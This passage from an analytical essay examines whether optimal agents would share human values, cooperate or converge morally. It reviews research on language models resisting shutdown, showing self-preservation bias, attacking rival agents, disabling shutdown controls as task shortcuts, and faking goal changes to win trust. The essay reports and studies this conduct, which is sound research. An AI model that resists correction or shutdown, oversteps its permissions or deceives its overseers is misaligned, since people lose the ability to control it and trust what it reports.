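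Yudkowsky has written more about dislike of boredom than about any other value. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he says that humans want a steady trickle of novelty for its own sake, and that this isn't the most efficient way to explore. A paperclip maximiser would put a lot of effort into research at the start, then less and less as the improvements got smaller. After that it would use the best method it had found "over and over and over again." The agent in the drug example also does this, running one trial and then giving everyone the same drug. One reader objected that Yudkowsky was describing his own taste, because plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, and another noted that some people enjoy playing *Mario Kart* thousands of times. This is a fair correction, but it makes the human value more particular, and so less likely to arise in an agent that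 wasn't given it.

Pain combines information about damage with a strong dislike of it. An agent with a body needs the information, and a limited agent may also need something that interrupts whatever else it is doing. An optimal agent would include the damage in its calculations, so its substitute for pain doesn't have to hurt. If an optimal robot could save a patient by burning its hand, and would never need the hand again, it would burn the hand without reluctance.

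Love of kin is much harder to derive from usefulness. Evolution favoured it because relatives share genes, which hardly matters for any goal except reproduction. A paperclip maximiser would protect copies of itself because they also make paperclips, but it would melt down a copy if the metal would yield more paperclips than the copy was going to make, and most parents don't value their children in this way. Whether dealing with other agents would make an optimal agent fair or honest is a separate question, because fairness and honesty can be useful even between strangers.

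Play gives the young an easy way to practise. Rentschler and Roberts describe a child playing hide-and-seek who searches unfamiliar places because what she learns may help her win later rounds. An optimal agent would practise for the same reason, probably in simulation, and would stop when more practice was no longer worth the effort. Adults, by contrast, often keep playing chess for decades after they stop improving.

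A sense of beauty can also be useful to a limited mind. Mathematicians often prefer elegant proofs, and elegance may be a quick sign that an idea is worth pursuing. An agent that could check every line of thought wouldn't need that sign. It is also hard to think of any goal, other than enjoying them, that would require an agent to find sunsets or human faces beautiful.

An optimal agent would therefore do much of what these drives make people do, but only to the extent that this served its goals. It would have little use for love of kin or for most of what people find beautiful.

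### Human ancestry or any learner's drives?

Yudkowsky explains human emotions by saying that evolution's instrumental policies became people's terminal values. For example, evolution favoured sex because it led to children, but people still enjoy sex when they use birth control.

This explanation suggests an argument for convergence. Evolution led humans to value useful things for their own sake, and many of the same things are useful to any agent that has to learn about the world, so other learning processes might produce similar drives. *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (2020) hypothesizes that evolution found curiosity as a way to encourage exploration early in life, and describes an automated search for programs that could do the same for a machine. Each candidate program gave a learning agent rewards in addition to its ordinary ones, and the search looked for programs that helped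 the agent across many environments. An agent with such a program finds things out because doing so is rewarding, much as a child does.

Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argues that ordinary training could similarly teach an AI system to seek power. People reward the system for completing tasks reliably, and many tasks require some power, such as money or access to computers, so training repeatedly reinforces seeking it. Turner thinks there is a decent chance that the reinforced parts of the system will come to seek power for the AI's own sake, and not only for the user's benefit. Jessica Taylor, whose essay on the difficulty of AI alignment supplied the pain asymbolia example, suggests that an AI mathematician might come to pursue a general sense of beauty picked up from mathematics. Such an agent would probably be worse at proving theorems than one that cared only about proofs, but training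 might produce it more easily.

The case against convergence is that although learning can turn means into ends, the ends depend on what was useful at the time. Human infants are helpless for years, so human parents are devoted to them. A species that laid thousands of eggs and left them might become intelligent without any such devotion. An AI system trained to fix software might come to value passing tests for its own sake. Drives that serve the same purpose can also differ. For example, an animal could explore out of restlessness or fear of crowding without ever enjoying a discovery.

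In a discussion with readers, Yudkowsky guessed how likely other minds are to share three human traits. He thought it highly probable that an intelligent species that evolved elsewhere would have something like pleasure and pain, moderately probable that it would have human-like boredom, and improbable that it would have a sense of humour. For a paperclip maximiser that had improved itself from computer code, he gave pleasure and pain a moderate probability and the other two a low one. The order is reasonable, because simple learners can use pleasure and pain, while humour has no obvious use outside a social life like ours.

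One reader in that discussion thought the details of human values could be lost without much harm. The chess computer Deep Blue judged positions with a formula that had about 8,000 parts. If the formula were lost, engineers who knew the aim was to win could write another, perhaps a better one. The reply was that this works because the parts were only means to winning. If Deep Blue had valued the parts for their own sake, a new formula that won more games would not have restored what it valued. For humans, the equivalent of winning is having descendants, and few people would give up friendship and music to have more descendants.

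Taylor's essay assumes that human values depend significantly on evolutionary history, while acknowledging that others attribute more to what any general learning system would settle on. Even if they are right, their argument applies to learners with limited computation. A drive saves computation, because an animal that enjoys exploring doesn't have to work out the value of each exploration. An optimal agent gains nothing from this, and loses a little whenever the drive leads it away from the action it calculated to be best. So the argument gives better reason to expect human-like drives in present AI systems than in an optimal agent.

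### Is value fragile?

If an optimal agent shared some human values and not others, would the result still be good by human standards? In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future not shaped by detailed inheritance from human morals would "contain almost nothing of worth", and that losing even one important value could be enough to ruin it. He imagined three minds that had nearly all human values:

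- A mind without boredom finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time.
- A mind that values feelings, but not whether they correspond to anything, feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither.
- A mind that doesn't value experience makes real discoveries, with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky was unsure whether this is possible.

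Some critics answer that an agent's pursuit of its goal would partly make up for two of these losses. An agent needs new information to reach almost any goal, so even a paperclip maximiser would do a lot of mathematics and engineering that people would find fascinating. It also needs accurate beliefs, so it would have a reason to make real discoveries rather than imaginary ones. This seems right as long as useful discoveries remain, but the drug example shows how the exploring ends. An agent with a whole galaxy to organise might keep exploring for a very long time. The critics' answer is weaker for the mind that doesn't value experience, because nobody knows whether reaching goals well requires anyone to enjoy anything.

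Taylor's doubt is different, because she expects human values to overlap, like the parts of a trained neural network that still works well after some of its neurons are destroyed. She also thinks avoiding pain is a better example of a basic value than boredom, because boredom mostly serves other values.

A small calculation illustrates the disagreement. Suppose a future is scored from 0 to 1 on each of ten human values, and an agent achieves 1 on nine of them and 0 on the tenth. The future is worth 0.9 if its worth is the average of the scores, but 0 if it is their product. Yudkowsky's argument requires at least some values to work like factors in a product. Taylor's redundancy makes it less likely that any score falls to 0. For example, if an agent lacked boredom but still wanted friendship, art and knowledge, those values would still give it reasons to do different things on different days.

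Redundancy therefore helps an agent that already has most human values, because those values can make up for a missing one. A paperclip maximiser has no human values that could do this. Taylor assumes that an AI wouldn't arrive at human values by default, but she questions how closely its values would need to match them.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that slightly wrong long-term goals lead to a nearly worthless future if an agent pursues them hard enough. He replies that people don't need to build such an agent. An AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power can have quite strange motives and still be safe, since its refusals only have to hold in the situations it actually meets. This may be good advice for engineers, but it doesn't make an optimal agent safer, because an optimal agent pursues its goals as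 hard as possible.

### Do trained language models show these drives?

Convergence is hard to test with language models because they learn from human writing before anyone trains them to reach goals. A model that resists shutdown may be reasoning that it can't finish its task while it is off, or it may be imitating what people write about death. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes such behaviour to goal pursuit by systems that have tools and understand their situation, not to a survival instinct.

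Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, suggest instead that such behavior comes from the human writing models are trained on. They put language models on a grid where moving used up energy and an agent with no energy died. The instructions described the world and the possible actions but gave no goal. The agents foraged, and in one experiment they reproduced and their population grew exponentially. When two agents had little energy and no source of more, GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83%. In another test, agents were told to fetch treasure but had to cross lethal poison to reach it. GPT-4o obeyed in 33% of trials, compared with 100% when the path was safe, but three other models always crossed the poison.

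The foraging agents had no goal that they needed to survive to achieve, because they were given no goal at all, so imitation of human writing is the more likely explanation for their survival behavior. The behavior also depended on the prompt, since GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17% when the prompt described the situation as a game. The percentages are consistent with only six trials per condition, so the differences between models may not be reliable.

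Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's advice about replacing an AI system depended on which system it was told it was. They told a model that it was a working system and asked whether a candidate with better test scores should replace it. Then they told the same model that it was the candidate and showed it the same scores. A model showed self-preservation bias if it recommended keeping the old system in the first role and replacing it in the second. Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models showed the bias more than 40% of the time. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4.

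A model that argued for whichever side it was given would also get a high score, so the test may measure partisanship more than a wish to survive. More reasoning reduced the bias. The rate for gpt-oss-20b was 70% with little reasoning, 55% with a medium amount and 38% with a lot. If models arrived at self-preservation by thinking about their goals, more thinking should have increased it. Here it looks more like a mistake that thinking partly corrects, which fits the example of the paperclip maximiser that welcomes a better successor. Models were also less biased when the prompt described the successor as a continuation of themselves. They showed some favouritism within product lines, which is the closest result in these experiments to love of kin.

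Training by example can produce self-preservation too. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on sample answers in which an AI argued against its own shutdown, citing its unfinished work and what it had learned about its users. The models then made such arguments in new conversations of up to eight turns.

In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues built a test called InstrumentalEval to find out whether language models trained by reinforcement learning pursue instrumental goals more than those trained on human feedback. It has 76 tasks in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking, making copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, deception, and appearing aligned for strategic reasons. Another language model judges whether each answer shows the behaviour. In some tasks, the instructions come close to requesting that behaviour. For example,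 one task puts the model in charge of a climate conference that sceptics may disrupt, with instructions to include any steps that humans might not immediately notice.

Finished models differ in size, data and much else, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, therefore used the same 76 tasks to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The model first learned to imitate sample answers, then learned from preferences between pairs of answers, and finally did reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and code.

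| Stage of training | Answers showing instrumental behaviour | Agreement between two judges |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% | 75% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 64% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 55% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 78% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 88% |

Preference training raised the rate, and reinforcement learning eventually brought it below where it had started. In a larger model from the same family, tested only after imitation training and at the end, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that getting a sum right gives a model little reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. That is plausible, and it suggests that training a model to reach narrow goals doesn't by itself produce these drives.

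The peak at step 200 is the least reliable result. About half the answers were counted as instrumental, so two judges guessing independently would agree about half the time, and the actual judges agreed 55% of the time. The later fall may also have a simpler explanation. Alparslan and colleagues cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, so if the later versions reasoned for longer, some of their responses may have been cut off before they described any plan.

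*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) examined what models did rather than what they wrote. Ten models attempted seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget or disabling the controls that would shut a machine down. Each task had eight versions, and each model tried every version three times. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut.

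Blocking the official procedure raised the number of shortcuts from 4 to 37 in 210 runs. In most cases the model had tried the official procedure first. Telling the models that the task was critically important made no difference.

Two of the versions come close to separating means from ends. The rules allowed the shortcut in both, but it helped with the task in only one. The models took the shortcut in 17 of 210 runs when it helped and in 1 of 210 when it didn't. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that behaviour doesn't reveal a model's goals, and the tasks were short, with little to gain from extra money or a longer life. Still, a model that wanted resources or survival for their own sake would have had a reason to take the shortcut even when it didn't help.

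## Would dealing with other agents lead an optimal agent to moral behaviour?

A paperclip maximiser that shares its world with other agents needs things from them, such as steel, information or a promise not to attack. It will probably get more of these if the others trust it. Some philosophers think morality comes from facts like this, and consists of rules that are in everyone's interest to keep. If they are right, an optimal agent might keep promises and respect property even though it cared nothing for beauty or family.

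### Morality as a bargain

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that morality is a rational constraint on the pursuit of one's own interest. When everyone in a group directly pursues their own interests, they often end up worse off than they could have been under some agreement. Gauthier proposed that moral rules are the rules rational people would agree to, given only their own preferences and their skill at satisfying them.

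For example, Ana earns $20 a day working alone and Ben earns nothing, but together they earn $100. Ana could gain at most $80 from working with Ben, if she took the whole $100. Ben could also gain at most $80, since Ana would refuse to work for less than $20. If Ana gets $60 and Ben gets $40, each gives up half of this possible gain. Under any other split, one of them gives up more than half, so Gauthier thought rational bargainers would choose this one. He also required that nobody start with an advantage they got by making others worse off, so Ana can't steal Ben's tools before they bargain.

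It is harder to explain why a rational agent would keep the agreement. Once Ben has done his share of the work, Ana could keep all the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes an objection to Thomas Hobbes that also threatens Gauthier. Jean Hampton argued that if reasoning prevents people from cooperating before they make an agreement, the same reasoning will lead them to break it afterwards.

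The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| You defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Defecting earns a player more whatever the other player does. It earns 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

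Gauthier argued that a rational agent would become a "constrained maximiser", which keeps its agreements with others who are disposed to keep theirs. Such an agent gets opportunities that an untrustworthy one doesn't, but only if others can tell which agents are trustworthy. Suppose a partner cooperates only with agents it judges trustworthy, and judges correctly with probability q. An agent that always cooperates earns 3 if the partner trusts it and 0 otherwise, which averages 3q. An agent that always defects earns 1 if the partner sees through it and 5 if it fools the partner, which averages q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q. The trustworthy agent earns more only if q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

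The economist Ken Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, calls this assumption that agents can read each other's characters the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy", and points out that newspapers are full of stories of successful deceit. An optimal agent would be better at deceit than any swindler, unless others could inspect how it worked.

In 2013 Gauthier gave a different account, in which rational agents seek an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. This change in what "rational" means makes it easier to show that cooperation is rational. But an agent that maximises expected utility would still cooperate only when that served its own goals.

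### When the players meet again

*The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore, 2007) explains how rational players can cooperate without seeing each other's character. Binmore accepts that they defect in a prisoner's dilemma they play once, which he finds no more paradoxical than strong swimmers drowning with their feet in concrete. But in most human dealings, the same people meet repeatedly and can punish each other. Vampire bats, which die if they go several nights without blood, feed hungry roostmates that have fed them before, even unrelated ones. David Hume described the same mechanism among people, writing that he learns to serve another "without bearing him any real kindness" because he expects a service in return.

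Suppose both players follow the "grim strategy" of cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. With a discount factor of γ, cooperating in every round is worth

R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ)

A player who defects now gets T once, and then P in every later round:

T + γP + γ²P + … = T + γP/(1 − γ)

Cooperating is at least as good if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ gives R ≥ T − γT + γP, and so

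γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 1/2. An agent with γ = 0.9 gets 30 from cooperating and 14 from defecting, so it cooperates. With γ = 0.3, it gets about 4.3 from cooperating and 5.4 from defecting, so it defects. The same arithmetic applies to a perfectly patient agent that is unsure how long the game will last, if γ is the chance of another round.

Cooperation is harder to sustain if both players know which round is the last. Neither has anything to lose by defecting in it, so both will. Then nothing they do in the second-last round can affect the last one, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* adds that constant defection is not the best reply to every opponent. A common exception is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Over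 ten rounds against it, always defecting earns 14 and always cooperating earns 30. The best policy, cooperating nine times and then defecting, earns 32. An optimal agent about to leave Earth for good would have the same reason to cheat the people it left behind.

### When one side is stronger

So far, both players have got a payoff of 1 from conflict. A player that could take most of what it wanted by force would get more. Suppose the stronger player's payoff from conflict rises and everything else stays the same.

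| Stronger side's payoff from conflict | Smallest γ at which it will cooperate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 4 | None (the formula gives 2) |

With a payoff of 4, the stronger side gets 5 now and 4 in every later round by defecting, or 3 in every round by cooperating. Defecting is better in every round, so the stronger side won't cooperate, whatever its discount factor.

The two sides might still reach a less equal bargain. If the weaker side always cooperates and the stronger one defects in 60% of rounds, the stronger side averages 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2 and the weaker one averages 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Both do better than in a conflict, which would give them 4 and 1. So patient players could keep this arrangement indefinitely, although few people would think it fair. If conflict gave the stronger side 4.5, this kind of bargain would fail. The stronger side would have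 to defect in at least 75% of rounds to match that, leaving the weaker side with at most 0.75, which is less than the 1 it would get from conflict.

These are cases of the folk theorem in game theory. If players are patient enough and can observe each other's behaviour, they can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than its minimax payoff, which is the most it can get when the others act to keep its payoff as low as possible. Cooperation therefore needs no outside enforcement, but the same conditions can sustain very many arrangements, some of them harsh.

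Binmore thinks fairness evolved as a way to choose among these arrangements, much as the French settled on driving on the right. In his view, fairness helps determine how people balance power but doesn't replace power. He thinks that if humans had evolved a different way of sharing, it would now seem just as well founded. This is a reason to doubt that an optimal agent would arrive at the human version of fairness. Binmore does find a common structure in the fairness norms of hunter-gatherers, which he traces to sharing food as insurance against hunger. A machine that could lose its power supply might also have reason to share as insurance, but a machine that could supply all its own needs would not.

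In *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* (2006), Herbert Gintis objects that the arrangements in the folk theorem are unstable when there are several players. For example, if each player defects by mistake in 1% of rounds and everyone follows the grim strategy, cooperation lasts about 50 rounds between two players but less than two rounds among a hundred. Milder punishments would help, and Binmore notes that people who live together usually prefer them. Gintis instead thinks humans are emotionally inclined to be generous to members of their group and to return favours.

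Binmore replies with laboratory evidence. Slightly more than half of people cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma. But when people repeatedly play games about contributing to a common fund, about 90% end up contributing nothing. Binmore thinks they start with habits that suit the repeated games of ordinary life, then learn that this game is different. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect an optimal agent to be moral. If Gintis is right, human generosity depends on emotions that the agent may not have, and if Binmore is right, it depends partly on habits that the agent would drop once they no longer helped it achieve its goal.

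### Changing one's goals to win trust

An AI could perhaps make its character readable to others by showing them its code. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) that such an agent might rewrite its own goals to become a more attractive partner. This would be an exception to Bostrom's claim that agents tend to keep their final goals unchanged.

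In one of their examples, an AI promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. To put numbers on it, suppose that treating the AI well loses Alice 1 and gains the AI 10, while giving the reward loses the AI 3 and gains Alice 3. Once she has treated it well, the AI ends up with 10 if it breaks its promise and 7 if it keeps it. Alice foresees this and refuses, so the AI gets nothing. But if the AI first adds a penalty of 5 for broken promises to its utility function, and Alice can see that it has, then it will keep its promise and she will agree. The AI ends up with 7 by the standards of its original goal.

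An agent would normally change its own utility function only if it expects the change to serve its current goals, it cares how other agents will treat it, and they can at least partly observe its utility function. An agent far more powerful than all the others does not care how they treat it, so it keeps its goals. Miller and colleagues therefore accept a weak form of the orthogonality thesis, that almost any combination of intelligence and goals is possible in some environment, but reject the strong form, that almost any combination is possible in every environment.

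Their most striking claim is that competition could make agents' utility functions nearly the same. It requires four more assumptions:

- many agents compete for resources they need to survive;
- an agent slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies;
- all of them have the same technology;
- they don't coordinate to limit the competition.

If giving more weight to influencing others always brings an agent more resources, an agent that gives it 50% of the weight in its utility function will lose to one that gives it 51%. The surviving agents will give it almost 100%. A former paperclip maximiser might then give only a tiny weight to paperclips.

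The last assumption is doubtful, because the agents would all prefer to set a limit and keep more of their original goals. But they would also be tempted to cheat on the limit, which is another repeated prisoner's dilemma. An agent would do even better if it only appeared to change its goals, or hid a program that would later change them back. The others would know this, so they might trust it less.

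Miller and colleagues also describe a case in which agents would not all end up alike. Suppose that when an aggressive agent meets a passive one, the aggressive agent gets 4 and the passive one gets 0. Two passive agents get 2 each, and two aggressive ones fight and get −2 each. If half the population is aggressive, both types average 1, so neither has an advantage.

Even if agents converged completely, the result might not be moral. An agent that wants to influence others has reason to become vengeful, because a credible threat of revenge deters attacks, and it may want to become an effective blackmailer. Honesty can also be a disadvantage. Suppose an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If everyone knows that the AI can't lie, it will say so whenever the castle is strong, so its silence will reveal that the castle is weak and the attacker will destroy it. If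 everyone knows that the AI can lie, the attacker learns nothing and only raids the surrounding fields. If the AI loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 2 when the fields are raided, it loses 5 on average when it can't lie and 2 when it can.

### Norms among civilisations that never meet

All these arguments depend on agents that can affect one another, but the researcher Andrew Critch has suggested that norms could arise even among civilisations too far apart to exchange a signal. He calls this "acausal normalcy". Such civilisations could still reason about each other, and about which norms others reasoning in the same way would accept. Earlier discussions focused on trades between two civilisations that simulate one another, but Critch thinks widely shared norms matter more, and that arguments and proofs are a more efficient way to reach them than simulation.

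This reasoning seems circular, since each civilisation's support depends on what the others will do. Critch answers with Payor's lemma. Let x mean "everyone supports the norm", and suppose everyone's policy is to support the norm if they can prove the sentence "if x is provable, then x is true".

1. If x is true, that sentence is true as well, so anyone with a proof of x can also prove the sentence.
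2. By everyone's policy, a proof of the sentence leads them all to support the norm. So if x is provable, x is true.
3. These steps have just proved the sentence, so everyone supports the norm.

Critch expects the most common norms to be about respecting boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border. Respecting a boundary means getting consent from whoever is on the other side before crossing it. He thinks boundaries are so basic to living things that many civilisations would find such norms agreeable. Respect for boundaries is closer to ordinary morality than anything on Omohundro's list of drives.

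But the lemma assumes that everyone already has the cooperative policy, and it holds whether x is a norm about consent or about making paperclips. The choice of norm depends on Critch's separate argument about boundaries, which is much less exact. He leaves open whether civilisations would value these norms as a means or for their own sake.

Distant civilisations also cannot punish an optimal agent for conquering its neighbours, because they will never find out. The agent loses by conquering them only if its decision is linked to decisions elsewhere, for instance because similar minds reason alike. Suppose following a norm means giving up 1 unit of value, and each of 1,000 civilisations would provide the agent with 0.01 units by following the norm too. If the agent's choice is linked to the choices of a fraction f of them, following the norm gains it 10f units, so it should do so only if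 f is above 1/10. An agent that counts only what its action causes would set f at zero and so would not follow the norm.

Readers of Critch's proposal raised both this limit and the problem of power. A civilisation that nobody can threaten gains little from an agreement, though it may not be sure that there is no stronger one. One reader thought the norms of powerful beings should therefore count for more, which would again make fairness depend on strength. Critch strongly doubts that AI systems would automatically discover and obey such norms, and doesn't offer them as a solution to AI safety.

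### Do language models cooperate when it pays?

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments that happen to test the threshold of 1/2. They used the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and varied the chance that a match would end after each round. Each tournament began with two copies of each of ten fixed strategies and two language models, making 24 players. In each of five phases, every player met every other, and the more successful strategies then gained copies while the less successful lost them. The models' instructions gave the payoffs, the chance of ending and the history of the match, and set the goal of maximising total score.

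| Chance of ending after each round | γ | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini behaved much as the formula recommends. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when it had the least reason to, and it died out by the third phase of that tournament. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, but the gap between 2% and 96% is too large to be the result of a few unlucky matches.

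Later models cooperate less in one-off games when told to maximise their own points. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four kinds of dilemma. On a scale from 0% (the result if everyone defects) to 100% (the result if everyone cooperates), the models averaged 7% in one-off games. They reached 59% with an 80% chance of another round against the same partner, and 80% with binding contracts. They mostly justified their choices by self-interest. This supports Binmore, since the models cooperated when the rules made it worthwhile and hardly at all otherwise. But when partners changed each round and could see each other's records, the models cooperated more when another round was less likely, which is the reverse of what the theory predicts.

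*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models on 38 games. In games with ten rounds and a known end, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, which is close to the best reply to tit-for-tat. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, or may not reason backwards from the end. Overall cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5% across models, although the models were about equally good at games of coordination and strategic depth. Cooperation was more closely related to which company developed a model than to the model's size or reasoning ability, which suggests that it depended more on training than on skill at reaching goals.

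As with the tests of self-preservation, these experiments can't show whether instrumental rationality would produce cooperation by itself, because the models were trained on human writing. That writing includes discussions of the prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat, and many stories in which loyalty is admirable. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory was of little use against new opponents in matches of uncertain length. That makes it unlikely that the models recalled particular moves, but they could still have recalled and applied the textbook rule that a shorter future favours defection.

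The wording of instructions matters far more to language models than it would to an optimal agent. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.2 agents play ten rounds, with 30 runs in each condition. When they presented the same strategic character in a descriptive format instead of a plain one, cooperation fell from 98.2% to 23.0%, though the payoffs were unchanged. Models don't reliably copy people's behaviour either. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) found that several small open models cooperated more than 80% of the time with changing partners, compared with 28.5% for humans. A cleaner test would need agents that learned to pursue goals without any human text.

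### Those who have nothing to offer

An agent can keep a bargain without caring about the other party. Ben fetched the penicillin only to get his $1,000 back. If he had promised the sister the drug in return for the money, he would have had a reason to keep his word as long as he needed her payment or her good opinion. But he would have had no reason to help a stranger who could never repay him if nobody would find out whether he had helped.

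Gauthier's theory has the same gap. It gives rational people no direct reason to include anyone who can neither benefit nor threaten them, such as some severely disabled people, or animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to include them. One suggestion is that everyone would buy insurance against becoming disabled, but healthy people would have no selfish reason to pay the same premium as people who already need care. Another is that people who depend on others contribute by helping to create a climate of trust. That may be true in human societies, but an agent that could inspect its partners' code would have less need for that trust.

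An agent that changes its utility function as part of a bargain could come to really care about the other party. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that starts giving weight to human flourishing while people can still switch it off. When it later becomes powerful enough to ignore them, it no longer wants to turn them into paperclips. But it makes the change only because it needs their trust at the time. If it had become powerful before it needed anyone, it would have had no reason to change, and people would have been in the position of animals in Gauthier's theory.

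Bargaining can protect those who can't bargain, but only indirectly. For example, Bob could refuse to deal with Jane unless she also accepts duties towards his dog, Rosko. An optimal agent might spare people for the same reason, but only if it needed to deal with another agent that already cared about them.

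## Do values converge as intelligence grows?

Bargaining improves an agent's behaviour only while the agent needs something from others. Intelligence might instead change what an agent wants, even when it needs nothing from anyone. People who think hard about ethics sometimes change their minds. A much better thinker might change its mind further, and perhaps all good thinkers would eventually reach the same values.

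### Four positions

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis does not specify how natural each combination of intelligence and final goal is. Arbital distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one, and Jessica Taylor describes two alternatives to the strong form.

- Weak orthogonality is the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist.
- Strong orthogonality adds that an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder to build than the goal is to pursue.
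- Full convergence, which Taylor calls the diagonality thesis, is the claim that final goals tend towards a single point as intelligence increases.
- Obliqueness, her own view, is that values change as intelligence increases but do not all meet.

Suppose a single number could describe what an agent wants, and two agents start at 0 and 10. If strong orthogonality is true, they can become as intelligent as they like and stay at 0 and 10. Under full convergence, both might end up at 6, and under obliqueness they might end up at 4 and 7. Weak orthogonality is compatible with all of these, because it concerns which minds are possible, and a tendency can have exceptions. (Miller and colleagues use "strong" differently, for a claim about every environment.)

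Yudkowsky defends orthogonality by imagining aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip people make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake should be able to do the same. The argument is convincing about planning, but it leaves open whether a mind that wanted paperclips would still want them after learning far more and rebuilding itself.

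### Why values might shift

Taylor starts from the fact that no limited agent can be perfectly rational in a complicated world. Such an agent therefore tends not to have a consistent utility function, though it gets closer to having one as it improves. Omohundro's traveller, whose preferences among three cities run in a circle, has no utility function, because no three numbers can be ordered that way. She can become consistent by reversing any one of her three preferences, but each reversal gives her a different favourite city, so better reasoning requires her values to change without determining what they change to.

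One objection to Taylor's argument is that an agent might have a consistent goal from the start. A chess program that looks two moves ahead and one that looks twenty ahead both aim at checkmate. The weaker program relies more on rough scores for positions, which change as it improves, but those scores are only a means to winning. Taylor's argument is therefore stronger for people and neural networks, which have no separately written goal, than for an agent with a short, explicit one.

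Taylor's model of a limited reasoner is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a betting market among programs. For statements that can be neither proved nor disproved, the probabilities can settle at different values depending on the algorithm's setup, but they shift along the way as it finds connections with other statements. Taylor suggests that utilities inside such a system would shift in the same way. They may, but a designer could keep the utility function outside the market, where bets would not affect it.

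She also argues that beliefs and values can be exchanged for one another. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the action a with the highest

Σ P(w) U(a, w)

where w runs over the ways the world might be. Only the product of probability and utility matters. If we multiply each P(w) by a positive number k(w), chosen so that the probabilities still add up to 1, and divide the utilities in that world by the same k(w), every action keeps its score.

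Suppose Ana and Ben are each deciding whether to take an umbrella. Ana thinks rain is unlikely but hates getting wet. Ben thinks rain is as likely as not, but he minds getting wet less than Ana does and minds carrying an umbrella more.

| | Chance of rain | Gain from the umbrella if it rains | Cost of carrying it if it's dry | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4 |
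| Ben | 0.5 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 3.2 = 0.4 |

Here k is 2.5 for rain and 0.625 for dry weather. Ana and Ben still make the same choices when they get new evidence. If they hear a forecast that is four times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one, Ana's estimate of the chance of rain rises to 50% and Ben's to 80%, and both take the umbrella. If the forecast favours a dry day by the same factor, their estimates fall to about 6% and 20%, and both leave it at home.

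Taylor infers that since intelligence affects beliefs, it probably affects values too. She considers this argument weaker than the one about consistency, and it has a gap. The algebra shows that an observer can't tell Ana's beliefs and values from Ben's by watching them. But Ana's dislike of getting wet did not change when she heard the forecast. An engineer who stored probabilities and utilities separately could likewise update one and leave the other alone. Taylor doubts that real minds separate the two so neatly. Human brains probably don't, but this doesn't follow from the algebra.

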